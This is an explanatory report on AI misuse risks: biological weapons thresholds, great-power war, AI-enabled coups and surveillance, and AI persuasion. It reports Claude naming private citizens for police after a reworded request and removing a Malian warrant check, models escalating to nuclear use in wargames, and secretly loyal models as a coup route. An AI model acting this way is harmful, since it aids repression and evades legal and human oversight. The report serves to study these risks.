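| February 2026 risk report | Very low but not negligible | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| June 2026, for Mythos 5 | Low but not negligible | Low, but higher than for any earlier model, with significant uncertainty |
| August 2026 risk report | Low | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

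Anthropic's August change to its estimate for known weapons supports the explanation about safeguards. The company raised the estimate after discovering the gap in its filters for contractors, although neither the weapons nor the people who might want them had changed.

Anthropic still used the word "low" in its rating for novel weapons, although it thought Mythos 5 posed more risk than any earlier model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's document, notes that two of the company's four main ratings had gone up but neither rose above "low". A reader who follows only the labels could miss a large increase in risk.

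### A threshold that changed in May

CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, has also changed. In February, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the definition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten on 26 May, a model crosses it only if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to such weapons.

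The new definition concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model must enable this team to take a weapon from design to use. Without the model, or with only the AI of 2023, the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon now needs only to be comparable to COVID-19. The company thus requires less damage than before but a larger contribution from the AI.

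Two weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It also stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Under the February wording, that could well have put the model over the threshold.

Zvi accuses Anthropic of moving the goalposts. Anthropic says it changed the threshold to match the danger it cares about more closely, and the new wording is certainly more specific. The company also took precautions despite the result. It released the model to the public as Fable 5, with filters that blocked almost all biology questions, and kept the unfiltered version for vetted partners. Still, "below CB-2" now covers models that may be of real use to a weapons programme.

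### What a handful of experts can show

The strongest sign that Mythos 5 might be over the threshold came from a harmless exercise about protecting a crop from disease. Anthropic paired six biologists, three of whom specialised in plant disease, with people skilled at using AI. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the 16 hours of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

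Anthropic takes this as a suggestion that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. With six teams, it is a weak suggestion. If specialist knowledge made no difference and every order of finish were equally likely, the chance that the top two places would both go to teams without a specialist is

3/6 × 2/5 = 20%

This result would be unsurprising if the advantage had disappeared, but it could also have happened by luck if a modest advantage remained. All six teams used Mythos 5, so the exercise can't show how large the gap would have been without it.

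But in another test, five teams used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Experts found that the model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas they considered new. It also showed poor judgement, sometimes carrying out plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic gave the most weight to these weaknesses and to its experience that AI does less well in real work than in tidy tests. The company could not check in a laboratory whether any of the model's biological designs would work.

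These assessments therefore depend heavily on a few people's opinions. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, a later model, agreed that it was probably below CB-2 but criticised how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. Some of the key exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected that one automated test gave the model too little computing time to show its full ability, and they found no sign that outsiders had assessed its help with weapons before release.

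The complaint about numbers is a serious one. Suppose that 30% of all qualified experts would consider a model dangerous enough to cross the threshold. The chance that none of three randomly chosen experts would think so is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

With ten experts, the chance of missing a substantial minority view drops to about 3%. A larger panel wouldn't help with a mistake the whole field shares, such as underestimating a kind of weapon nobody has thought about.

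The reviewers' agreement with Anthropic adds only a little confidence, because they relied on the evidence the company chose to publish. An outside group with access to the private results could add more. The reviewers want such a group to review every major model, as SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has done for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

### Help for experts and help for beginners

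Trials with beginners, such as the eight-week laboratory study, provide little evidence about novel weapons. A beginner who follows a model's instructions can at best copy something that exists, whereas a team of experts might produce something new. In the chemical tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic also found that people with more expertise got more help from the model, probably in part because experts can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

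The usual replies are that there are few such experts, that they rarely want mass death, and that they need AI less than anyone else. How much these replies matter depends on the size of the disaster. The earlier formula for added harm shows why, using invented numbers and assuming that AI changes only the chance of success:

| | Attempts per decade | Rise in chance of success | Deaths from a success | Added expected deaths per decade |
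|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners, known weapon | 20 | 0.1 percentage points | 1 million | 20,000 |
| Experts, novel weapon | 0.2 | 1 percentage point | 100 million | 200,000 |

Here the experts account for ten times as much expected harm despite making a hundredth as many attempts. But that lead is fragile, because the two rows would be equal if experts tried once in 500 years instead of once in 50, if AI raised their chances by only a tenth of a percentage point, or if the novel weapon killed 10 million people.

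The claim that experts need AI less is fairly convincing for known weapons, which some well-resourced groups could make without AI. Zvi replies that making a project much easier still matters. The claim is weaker for novel weapons, because no expert has made one before and one person rarely knows every field involved. Several reviewers of Mythos 5 said it gave combined design help that "few people could provide on demand".

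Experts' reluctance to kill is also a safeguard that AI might remove. A programme that needs a world-leading specialist has to find one who is willing, and each person it approaches may refuse or inform on the others. If each recruit independently had a 10% chance of exposing the project, it would stay secret 35% of the time with ten recruits and 73% of the time with three. A model without safeguards can do some of the work that would otherwise need more recruits, and it is much less likely to alert the authorities.

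Yet governments have recruited scientists without AI. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, and according to Anthropic most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A large state can deceive or pressure its experts. AI would probably make more difference to a smaller state or a private group that can't do either.

### States and lone attackers

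States have the means to develop such a weapon but little reason to use it. A contagious disease worse than COVID-19 would be likely to reach the attacker's own people, and a government could hardly vaccinate them all secretly. In the known cases from recent decades, states used biological and chemical weapons against particular people or places, as in assassinations and the chemical attacks in Syria's civil war, and a pandemic could not be targeted that way.

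A state might still want the weapon as a deterrent, or because it suspects that a rival is building one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive programmes. If nobody intends to use the weapon, the greater danger may be an accident. In 1979, a leak from a Soviet military laboratory killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. That disease didn't spread from person to person, and a leak of one that does could be far worse.

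States are also the attackers best able to get around an AI company's controls. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model. It doesn't believe such states currently prioritize this.

A few people do want to kill as many others as possible, and fear of retaliation or of harming their own side wouldn't stop them. But acting alone, they lack the money, staff and time for original weapons research. Anthropic's threat model excludes lone attackers for now, and the company says it will add them if models become good enough to make the danger plausible.

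The worst combination is a lone attacker inside a state programme. The army scientist the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters already had the skill and the access. A government could develop a novel weapon without intending to use it and still put it within reach of an employee who would. AI that helped the programme succeed would have helped that employee too, even if he never used the AI himself.

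### Five cases with unclear motives

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biological research that might also serve a weapons programme. The scientists worked in places where the company doesn't offer its models and had got around its restrictions. Several had links to state-backed research, and one project was planned for a military institute. Some of the work could have made diseases or toxins more dangerous, but it could also have led to vaccines or medicines.

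Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and it withheld their names partly to protect them. The help they received varied a lot. In one case, some of the company's weakest models gave mostly clerical help. In another, a newer model drafted an entire funding application in about an hour.

ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) is right about the outcome, since Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the headline overstates how well the filters worked. The filters stopped or limited the most dangerous requests in two of the five cases. In the other three, most of the work went through because Anthropic had designed the filters to keep beginners away from known weapons. The operator behind one of the cases returned within days of a ban.

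The scientists' secrecy is weaker evidence of bad intentions than it seems. An honest researcher in a country without access to Claude would also have to break the rules to use it. Suppose that 1% of state-linked projects like these serve a weapons programme, and that 80% of those conceal what they are doing, compared with 40% of the innocent ones. Among the projects that conceal something, the share serving a weapons programme is

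(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.4) ≈ 2%

Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. One of the researchers told Claude to keep descriptions of the materials vague in official progress reports, which is more troubling, although scientists also hide details from competitors. Concealment makes a project twice as likely to be harmful, but 98% of the projects are still innocent.

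These cases are good evidence that state-linked scientists doing sensitive work want American AI models and will evade controls to get them, and that a filter can't reliably distinguish a weapon maker from a drug developer when both ask for the same thing. They don't show that Claude has brought any weapon closer to completion, and Anthropic says so.

More importantly, Anthropic admits in the same publication that it is no longer confident its models are well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It had been confident of this for its 2025 models, but for current models it writes, "we cannot make that same assurance". Anthropic doesn't claim to have found that current models give such help, but it has lost its main reason for calling the risk low. Its case that the risk is low now depends more on its safeguards and on the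 hope that few capable groups want such a weapon.

### Weapons that need new factories

Martin thought nanoweapons, advanced nuclear arms and orbital weapons were far off because they would probably need both new science and automated manufacturing. AI could speed up the science considerably without making the manufacturing much faster.

A weapons group in northern Yemen faced this problem with much simpler technology. According to Anthropic, the group used Claude in place of software engineers while working on guided rockets and missiles. It test-fired one rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong. Even with Claude's help, the group still had to build the rocket, fire it and learn from the failure.

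The limit can be written as

total time = physical work + (desk work ÷ speed-up)

Suppose a project needs 15 years of building and testing and 5 years of desk work. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, the total falls from 20 years to 15.5. Even infinitely fast desk work would leave 15 years. But if AI made desk work ten times faster and building and testing twice as fast, the total would fall to 8 years.

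AI research got faster in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic sees signs that its models' ability to carry out research on their own is accelerating. Anthropic also looked for effects in other fields. Zvi recounts that one person it interviewed thought AI had sped up robotics research by about 10%. Language models had not yet shortened development much in biotechnology because of physical bottlenecks. It was mostly too early to tell for weapons and nanotechnology.

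Interviews with a few people are weak evidence, and Anthropic's reasoning about automated research has had problems before. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, in any field, was very low. METR concluded that the argument did not adequately support the claim, but did not show that the claim was false. By August, Anthropic was calling the risk low rather than very low, and was less confident than before.

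The progress of 2026 is therefore a reason to expect the scientific part of Martin's forecast sooner, but a much weaker reason to expect the weapons themselves sooner. If robotics research went 10% faster, ten years of work would take about nine. AI that could run laboratories and factories with little human help would change the forecast far more, as would simulations good enough to replace most physical tests.

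## Could AI make a war between great powers likelier or worse?

AI could make a great-power war more dangerous without producing any new weapon. Russia and the United States already have enough nuclear weapons to kill hundreds of millions of people, and AI could make a government more likely to use them by mistake or give it a new reason to start a war. Autonomous weapons have reached the battlefield and governments are exploring AI advisers, but no great-power war has started because of AI. The evidence that AI might cause one comes mostly from theory and from games in which language models play national leaders.

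### Why some authors leave war out of misuse

By Shah and colleagues' definitions, an army that uses its own government's AI as intended is not misusing it, and a war that grows out of an arms race would be a structural risk. The survey behind Martin's ranking also listed AI-driven war separately from misuse.

Martin counts war as misuse because it results from human decisions and because technical fixes help less with it than with misaligned AI. Martin admits that the boundary is blurry. The report leaves out wars that AI systems start because they are bad at cooperating, but includes wars that result entirely from failed bargaining and that nobody in charge endorsed.

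The choice of label matters because different labels suggest different remedies. Martin recommends restricting military access to the most advanced models, which is how a company would treat any customer likely to misuse its product. That could slow an army that buys its AI from a private company, but not a state that builds its own, which only a treaty or the fear of retaliation might restrain.

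### Martin's case for putting war first

Martin ranks war first partly because it has a long record, which allows at least a rough estimate of how bad it could get. Martin cites an analysis of past battle deaths by Stephen Clare and Rani Martin, who found it plausible that they follow a power law. In that case, the chance that a war kills more than x people is proportional to

x⁻ᵃ

where a is a number estimated from past wars. If a is 0.5, wars that kill 100 times as many people are only 10 times rarer. If a is 1, they are 100 times rarer. A small error in a therefore makes a huge difference for wars far larger than any on record. The analysis very roughly puts the background risk of human extinction from major war at about 1%, though Martin doesn't make clear over what period.

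A war between great powers also has a known route to mass destruction, since nuclear weapons exist and a losing side might use them. Martin accepts that a nuclear war alone would probably not cause extinction, so the argument that war is the greatest existential threat depends partly on the more speculative weapons discussed in the previous section. Even without those weapons, a war could kill hundreds of millions of people.

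AI might also weaken deterrence, which works because each side expects that the other could strike back even after a surprise attack. More accurate missiles, better missile defences or cyberattacks on command systems could make a government doubt that its weapons would survive. It might then feel pressure to use them first. Martin thinks some new technologies could plausibly favour attackers, but says the claim that deterrence would collapse completely "needs more justification".

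### Less time to think

In Martin's Catalytic Conflict scenario, a Russian monitoring system mistakes a military exercise for a drone attack. NATO panics and strikes first because its leaders have no time to check. Martin worries that people could keep legal control over such decisions while losing real control, because they would have only moments to approve what a machine recommends.

The Cold War had several false alarms that ended safely because somebody doubted them. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was an error. The danger from such alarms can be written as

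yearly risk of a mistaken launch = false alarms per year × chance that nobody catches one in time

Suppose there are two serious false alarms a year and people mistake one in a thousand for a real attack. The risk of such a mistake is then about 0.2% a year. If faster weapons leave people so little time that they mistake one in a hundred, the risk rises to about 2%. But if AI also makes the warning system better at recognising harmless events, so that a serious false alarm happens only once every five years, the risk falls back to about 0.2%.

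An AI adviser might also calm a crisis by catching human errors, so Martin rates the overall effect of automated command on the risk of war as unclear. This benefit is most reasonable to hope for from systems that advise people and don't connect sensors directly to weapons. Heads of state would surely expect to be consulted before a nuclear launch, and commanders would want to be able to stop an automated response.

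Much depends on how armed forces use the time AI saves them. If AI analyses a radar signal in ten seconds instead of five minutes, a president could have almost five more minutes to think, or generals could plan for a faster response, which would pressure the other side to speed up too.

### Fear that a rival will pull ahead

A government might start a war because it expects to be much weaker later. In Martin's 60 Second War, the United States and China both believe that a lead of a few months in AI could bring lasting dominance. Such a belief is dangerous even if it is false. Taiwan is an obvious flashpoint because its factories make many of the advanced chips that AI needs.

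A simple model shows when such a war might look attractive. Suppose a leader values keeping the country's present position at 1 and falling under a rival's domination at 0. If q is the chance that the rival gains a decisive lead, waiting is worth 1 − q. If w is the chance that a war would remove the threat and c is the cost of fighting it, attacking is worth w − c. The leader prefers to attack only if

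q > 1 − w + c

If war had a 60% chance of success and a cost of 0.3, the leader would have to think the rival at least 70% likely to gain a decisive lead before attacking made sense. If the rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons, the cost might be 0.9, and no probability of a rival lead would justify an attack. But if the leader came to believe that AI offered an 80% chance of a quick victory at a cost of 0.1, a perceived 30% chance of falling behind would be enough. An arms race is therefore most dangerous when it makes governments fear falling behind and doubt each other's ability to retaliate.

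The main reply is that leads in AI have been short. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by about half a year on cyber tasks, so a government that falls behind has reason to expect to catch up. A war over Taiwan's chip factories could also destroy them. The reply would be weaker if AI began improving itself so quickly that a half-year lead became decisive, or if leaders merely believed this had happened. Martin also notes that China would have great difficulty occupying Taiwan, although a leader who saw the opportunity disappearing might try anyway.

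### Cheap weapons and the cost of fighting

Autonomous weapons could let a government fight without sending many of its own people to die. Martin thinks these weapons lower the threshold for conflict and may be especially useful to weaker forces, because some are little more than commercial drones with new software. A government with a large army of machines would also need to recruit and train far fewer soldiers.

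But losing a machine gives a government less reason to retaliate than losing a pilot. In 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Autonomous weapons may also hit their targets more precisely, and armies are developing defences against them. Martin thinks these weapons could even be stabilising, and that it would take enormous numbers of them to do more damage than a nuclear war.

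Both arguments may be right. Cheap drones could cause more small clashes while making each one less likely to grow. The total risk would then depend on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either well.

### Language models as national leaders

Two studies from 2024 started much of the current work on AI in simulated crises. Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a game about a US-China conflict and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. The models in both studies are now long out of date.

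*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a more elaborate game, in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each led one of two nuclear-armed superpowers. On every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program imitated an accident by replacing one side's choice with a more extreme one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

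The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in all but one game (95%), in which GPT-5.2 played itself. In 76% of the games, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning a nuclear attack on the enemy's homeland. The percentages below are shares of each model's appearances, counting both sides when a model played itself.

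| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times after choosing a lesser nuclear option that a simulated accident escalated. No model chose any of the eight options to concede or surrender. Nuclear threats and attacks were also poor deterrents, since the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them.

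GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A test without deadlines could therefore have made the model look much safer than it was.

The 95% figure is weak evidence of how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", and every game ended with a winner, so the models had little to gain from compromise. The games with deadlines also used different stories from the open-ended ones, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change in GPT-5.2. In the games about a rising power and a declining one, models always argued for acting before the balance shifted. That seems to support the fear of preventive war, but the instructions included a warning to a model that its opportunity might not come again.

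Jensen and colleagues tested single decisions involving real rather than invented countries. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered each version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time, and most of those choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

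A small chance per decision can still become a large chance per game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions for the two sides together. If each decision independently carried a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 45%

So the length of the games could explain part of the gap between the two studies, and the rules and the choice of models probably explain much of the rest.

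The models' answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, about the rate (44%) expected from a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time. But such a model would agree in at least four runs about 84% of the time, and the real figure was 67%, so on some prompts the models were much less predictable. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three chose them more often when the prompt added that the country's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was possible.

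The language of a prompt can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and launching them guaranteed victory. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. High launch rates are unsurprising under these rules, but the rules can't explain the difference between languages.

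These experiments are good evidence that officials shouldn't rely on one answer from one model in a crisis. They are much weaker evidence about what governments would do, because the models decided alone. As Payne says, nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A more useful experiment would give experienced officials the same crisis with and without an AI adviser, which could show whether aggressive advice makes them more aggressive or is ignored.

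### Martin's forecast two years later

In November 2024, Martin placed autonomous drones and automated command more than five years away. That forecast already looks too slow for drones. Martin said that simple versions already existed, so the forecast was mainly about widespread and more capable ones. Mills (2026) reports in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* that countries seeking binding rules on autonomous weapons cited AI-powered weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. But "AI-powered" could describe a drone that steers itself towards a target a person has chosen, or one that chooses the target itself.

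The United States now plans to organise a command around such weapons. *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Weeks, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 and that it still needs approval from Congress. The command would spread autonomous and robotic weapons across the armed forces and start work by October 2027, less than three years after Martin's report. Two months after the announcement, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the work, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The plan suggests that the Pentagon doesn't intend to wait until 2030, though it doesn't prove that the weapons will work or arrive on time.

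International rules are developing more slowly. On 21 November 2026, the 128 states at a UN conference agreed to start drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The American command could therefore open about a year before the draft is due. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). A treaty without the main producers of these weapons would do little to prevent a war between great powers.

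Martin's forecast has held up better for automated command. Language models are entering defence and national-security work, but mostly to help with analysis and planning. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. There is no public evidence that any state has given an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons.

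The United States and China may have gone a little further. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes the understanding as covering only major decisions and notes that neither side has explained how it would work. An agreement covering "any" military decision could rule out a drone that picks its own targets, while one covering only "major" decisions might apply to little besides nuclear weapons.

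"Involved" is vague as well, since an officer with five seconds to press a button would count as involved. Martin also doubts that one country could verify whether another was using AI to command its forces. The understanding could still be useful if it leads to a working arrangement for handling false alarms, which would benefit both governments even if they didn't trust each other.

None of this has led to the catastrophe in Martin's scenarios. Russia, a nuclear power, has fought in Ukraine since 2022 without using nuclear weapons, even as drones became central to the war. That is mildly reassuring, but even if the risk had been 10% a year, there would have been about a 66% chance of four years without nuclear use. Also, two nuclear powers fight each other directly in both of Martin's war scenarios, which hasn't happened in Ukraine.

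## Could AI let a small group take power and keep it?

Authoritarian governments already use AI to watch and silence people. No one is known to have overthrown a democracy with AI's help, and a permanent worldwide dictatorship is only a scenario. These three outcomes differ so much in severity and evidence that a single rating for "power centralisation", such as the Delphi panel's 18%, can't describe them all. AI could make each of them easier by reducing the number of people whose help a ruler needs.

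### Surveillance with a smaller staff

In 1989, East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch a population of 16 million, or roughly one for every 180 residents. If AI had let each employee do the work of ten, 9,000 could have done the same job. A smaller force costs less and is easier for a ruler to keep loyal.

The surveillance cases that Anthropic described in September 2026 point in this direction. A Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious groups once needed many teams of analysts, but is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. In Iran, two units linked to the security agencies used Claude to build surveillance tools. One of them also had Claude analyse more than 155,000 social media posts, and picked out 39 opposition accounts to monitor.

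In Mali, a much poorer country, a single consultant used Claude to build a system that covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The consultant was probably working with the state intelligence service. The system can write an intelligence file on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had Claude remove the warrant check from the part of the system that writes the files.

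These cases are good evidence that AI saves security services labour. They don't show how many more people the police arrested as a result, and most of the targets were dissidents and minorities whom the same governments had pursued for years. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI found signs that Chinese police were putting a lot of labour and money into a long campaign to silence critics. So either AI hasn't yet made repression cheap for China, or China has spent the savings on more repression.

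AI companies can obstruct this work, but not reliably. Claude refused the Iranian units' overt requests for profiling and propaganda, yet it helped with much of their software. In one Chinese case, it refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but when the user asked in a different way, it gave guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to "control". The Malian system runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account doesn't switch it off.

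### Whose cooperation a coup needs

Nobody can seize a country alone, because soldiers have to surround the parliament, officials have to carry out the new orders, and technicians have to keep the power on. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. In December 2024, some of the soldiers sent to South Korea's National Assembly moved so reluctantly that lawmakers could meet and vote down martial law within hours.

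Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this check by replacing the people whose refusal matters. They are mainly concerned with future systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons development. They describe three ways a small group might use them:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the person at the top.
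- Someone at an AI company could secretly make its models loyal to one person, and those models could later end up running parts of the government or the army.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to outplan and outfight anyone who might stop them.

Replacing only some of the people with machines could make a large difference. Suppose a president needs 15 of 20 army units to obey an illegal order, and each unit independently has a 60% chance of obeying. The chance that at least 15 obey is about 13%. If machines that always obey replace ten of the units, only five of the ten remaining human units need to obey, and the chance rises to about 83%.

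Real units don't decide independently, because soldiers look at what other soldiers are doing. A few early refusals can spread through an army, but so can the belief that the coup has already succeeded. Obedient machines on the streets would encourage that belief.

The main objection is that no army is close to replacing half its units. Even the weapons of the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would need people to maintain, supply and command them. Automating an army takes years, so legislators and generals have time to insist on safeguards. Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards such as AI systems that refuse to help with a coup and audits for hidden loyalties. But many AI companies' safety frameworks don't cover this danger, and people have no reason to object to a loyalty that is hidden from them until it is too late.

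An AI system might also refuse an illegal order, as a soldier might. A Russian-speaking operator who ran a propaganda effort through a radio station in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused. However, a ruler who controls how a model is trained could remove this protection. Someone whose AI refuses can also try another model, and doesn't face the risk that a refusing soldier will warn others.

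The same operator used Claude to write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude also scored the staff's articles and recommended whom to fire. This was a small operation, nothing like a coup, but it suggests that AI could weaken officials' check on a ruler before it replaces any of them. A ruler who still needs officials could use AI to find the disloyal ones.

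On this evidence, the argument is strongest for a leader who already holds office and legally commands the army. Such a leader could automate the government in the name of efficiency and give an illegal order later. Outsiders would first have to get control of the AI systems, which is probably as hard as winning over the generals used to be.

### From one country to the whole world

Martin is skeptical of global totalitarianism because a totalitarian state that controlled one country would still have to gain control of the others. Unless they chose to submit, it would need overwhelming force to conquer them or extraordinarily effective persuasion to win them over.

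Taking power by force looks very difficult. In Martin's story of Chinese world conquest, China would have to be confident of winning a nuclear war, or not care how many of its people died. Martin compares the necessary military advantage to a lead of a century or more, but leads in AI have lasted months. A company that tried to take over the world would have to build an obedient superintelligent AI in secret, keep its staff quiet and act before its rivals caught up.

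This argument assumes that AI advances gradually. If progress were much faster, even a short lead could be decisive. Martin accepts that a company could take over under those conditions, but sees unwillingness to try as the main barrier. That is a judgement about a handful of executives, and one of them might be willing.

Davidson and colleagues' mechanism also weakens the second requirement, at least within a country, because a ruler whose police and factories run themselves has less need of the public's belief. In Martin's similar scenario of mass unemployment, *Let Them Eat Cake*, people who no longer work can't strike, and automated forces can put down their protests. But Martin points out that even a little redistribution in such a rich economy would prevent the poverty in the story, so the scenario requires that elected governments have already lost most of their power.

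The mechanism does little to weaken Martin's point about the rest of the world. A dictator who no longer needs his own army's cooperation still faces foreign armies, some with nuclear weapons. A coup in one country is therefore much more plausible than a world dictatorship, though a world dictatorship would be considerably more likely if the coup happened in the country that led in AI.

### Plenty of propaganda, few readers

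The other requirement, persuasion, is easier to test. Anthropic found nine cases in which people used Claude for influence operations, meaning deceptive efforts to shape public opinion. It rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One (content confined to a single community on one platform) to Six.

| Category | Operations |
|---|---|
| One | Fake grassroots posts in Kenya |
| Two | A network of fake news sites for paying clients; an election-manipulation service aimed at Malaysia; a campaign linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group |
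| Three | Propaganda by Iranian state institutions; invented news for rural Bangladesh; a campaign directed by officials of the United Arab Emirates |
| Four | The radio station in the Central African Republic |

The ninth case, which Anthropic did not rate, involved people writing for Russian state media. One of their posts had about 2,000 views, and some of their text was broadcast.

AI made the material easy to produce, but it didn't supply an audience. The network that worked for paying clients published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 websites, and most of the articles that Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest. The operations with the widest genuine reach used radio or television stations that people already followed. The Malaysian service's own software recorded millions of views, but it was also designed to generate artificial views.

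Reach was low partly because Anthropic shut down several operations before they could find an audience. Anthropic can also lose track of the material once it leaves Claude. And the scale measures how far a message spread, not whether anyone believed it. OpenAI has found similar activity. In August 2026, it banned accounts that it linked to a pro-Russian operation, which promoted a think tank by putting real researchers' names on work that wasn't theirs (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*).

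### What happens when people do listen

AI is very persuasive once it has someone's attention. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the policy by text with an AI model or a human persuader and rated it again. A comparison group had a neutral conversation about something else.

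| Persuader | Average shift, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, and the best could win cash prizes. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

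The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and false claims worked about as well as true ones, so propaganda may not fail just because it is untrue.

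But these effects faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The donation experiment left no detectable effect after about four and a half months.

The volunteers had also agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A company that wanted to influence its users secretly would have to wait for them to raise the subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this kind of influence on 3,160 American voters who used a specially built chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally. Another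 group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

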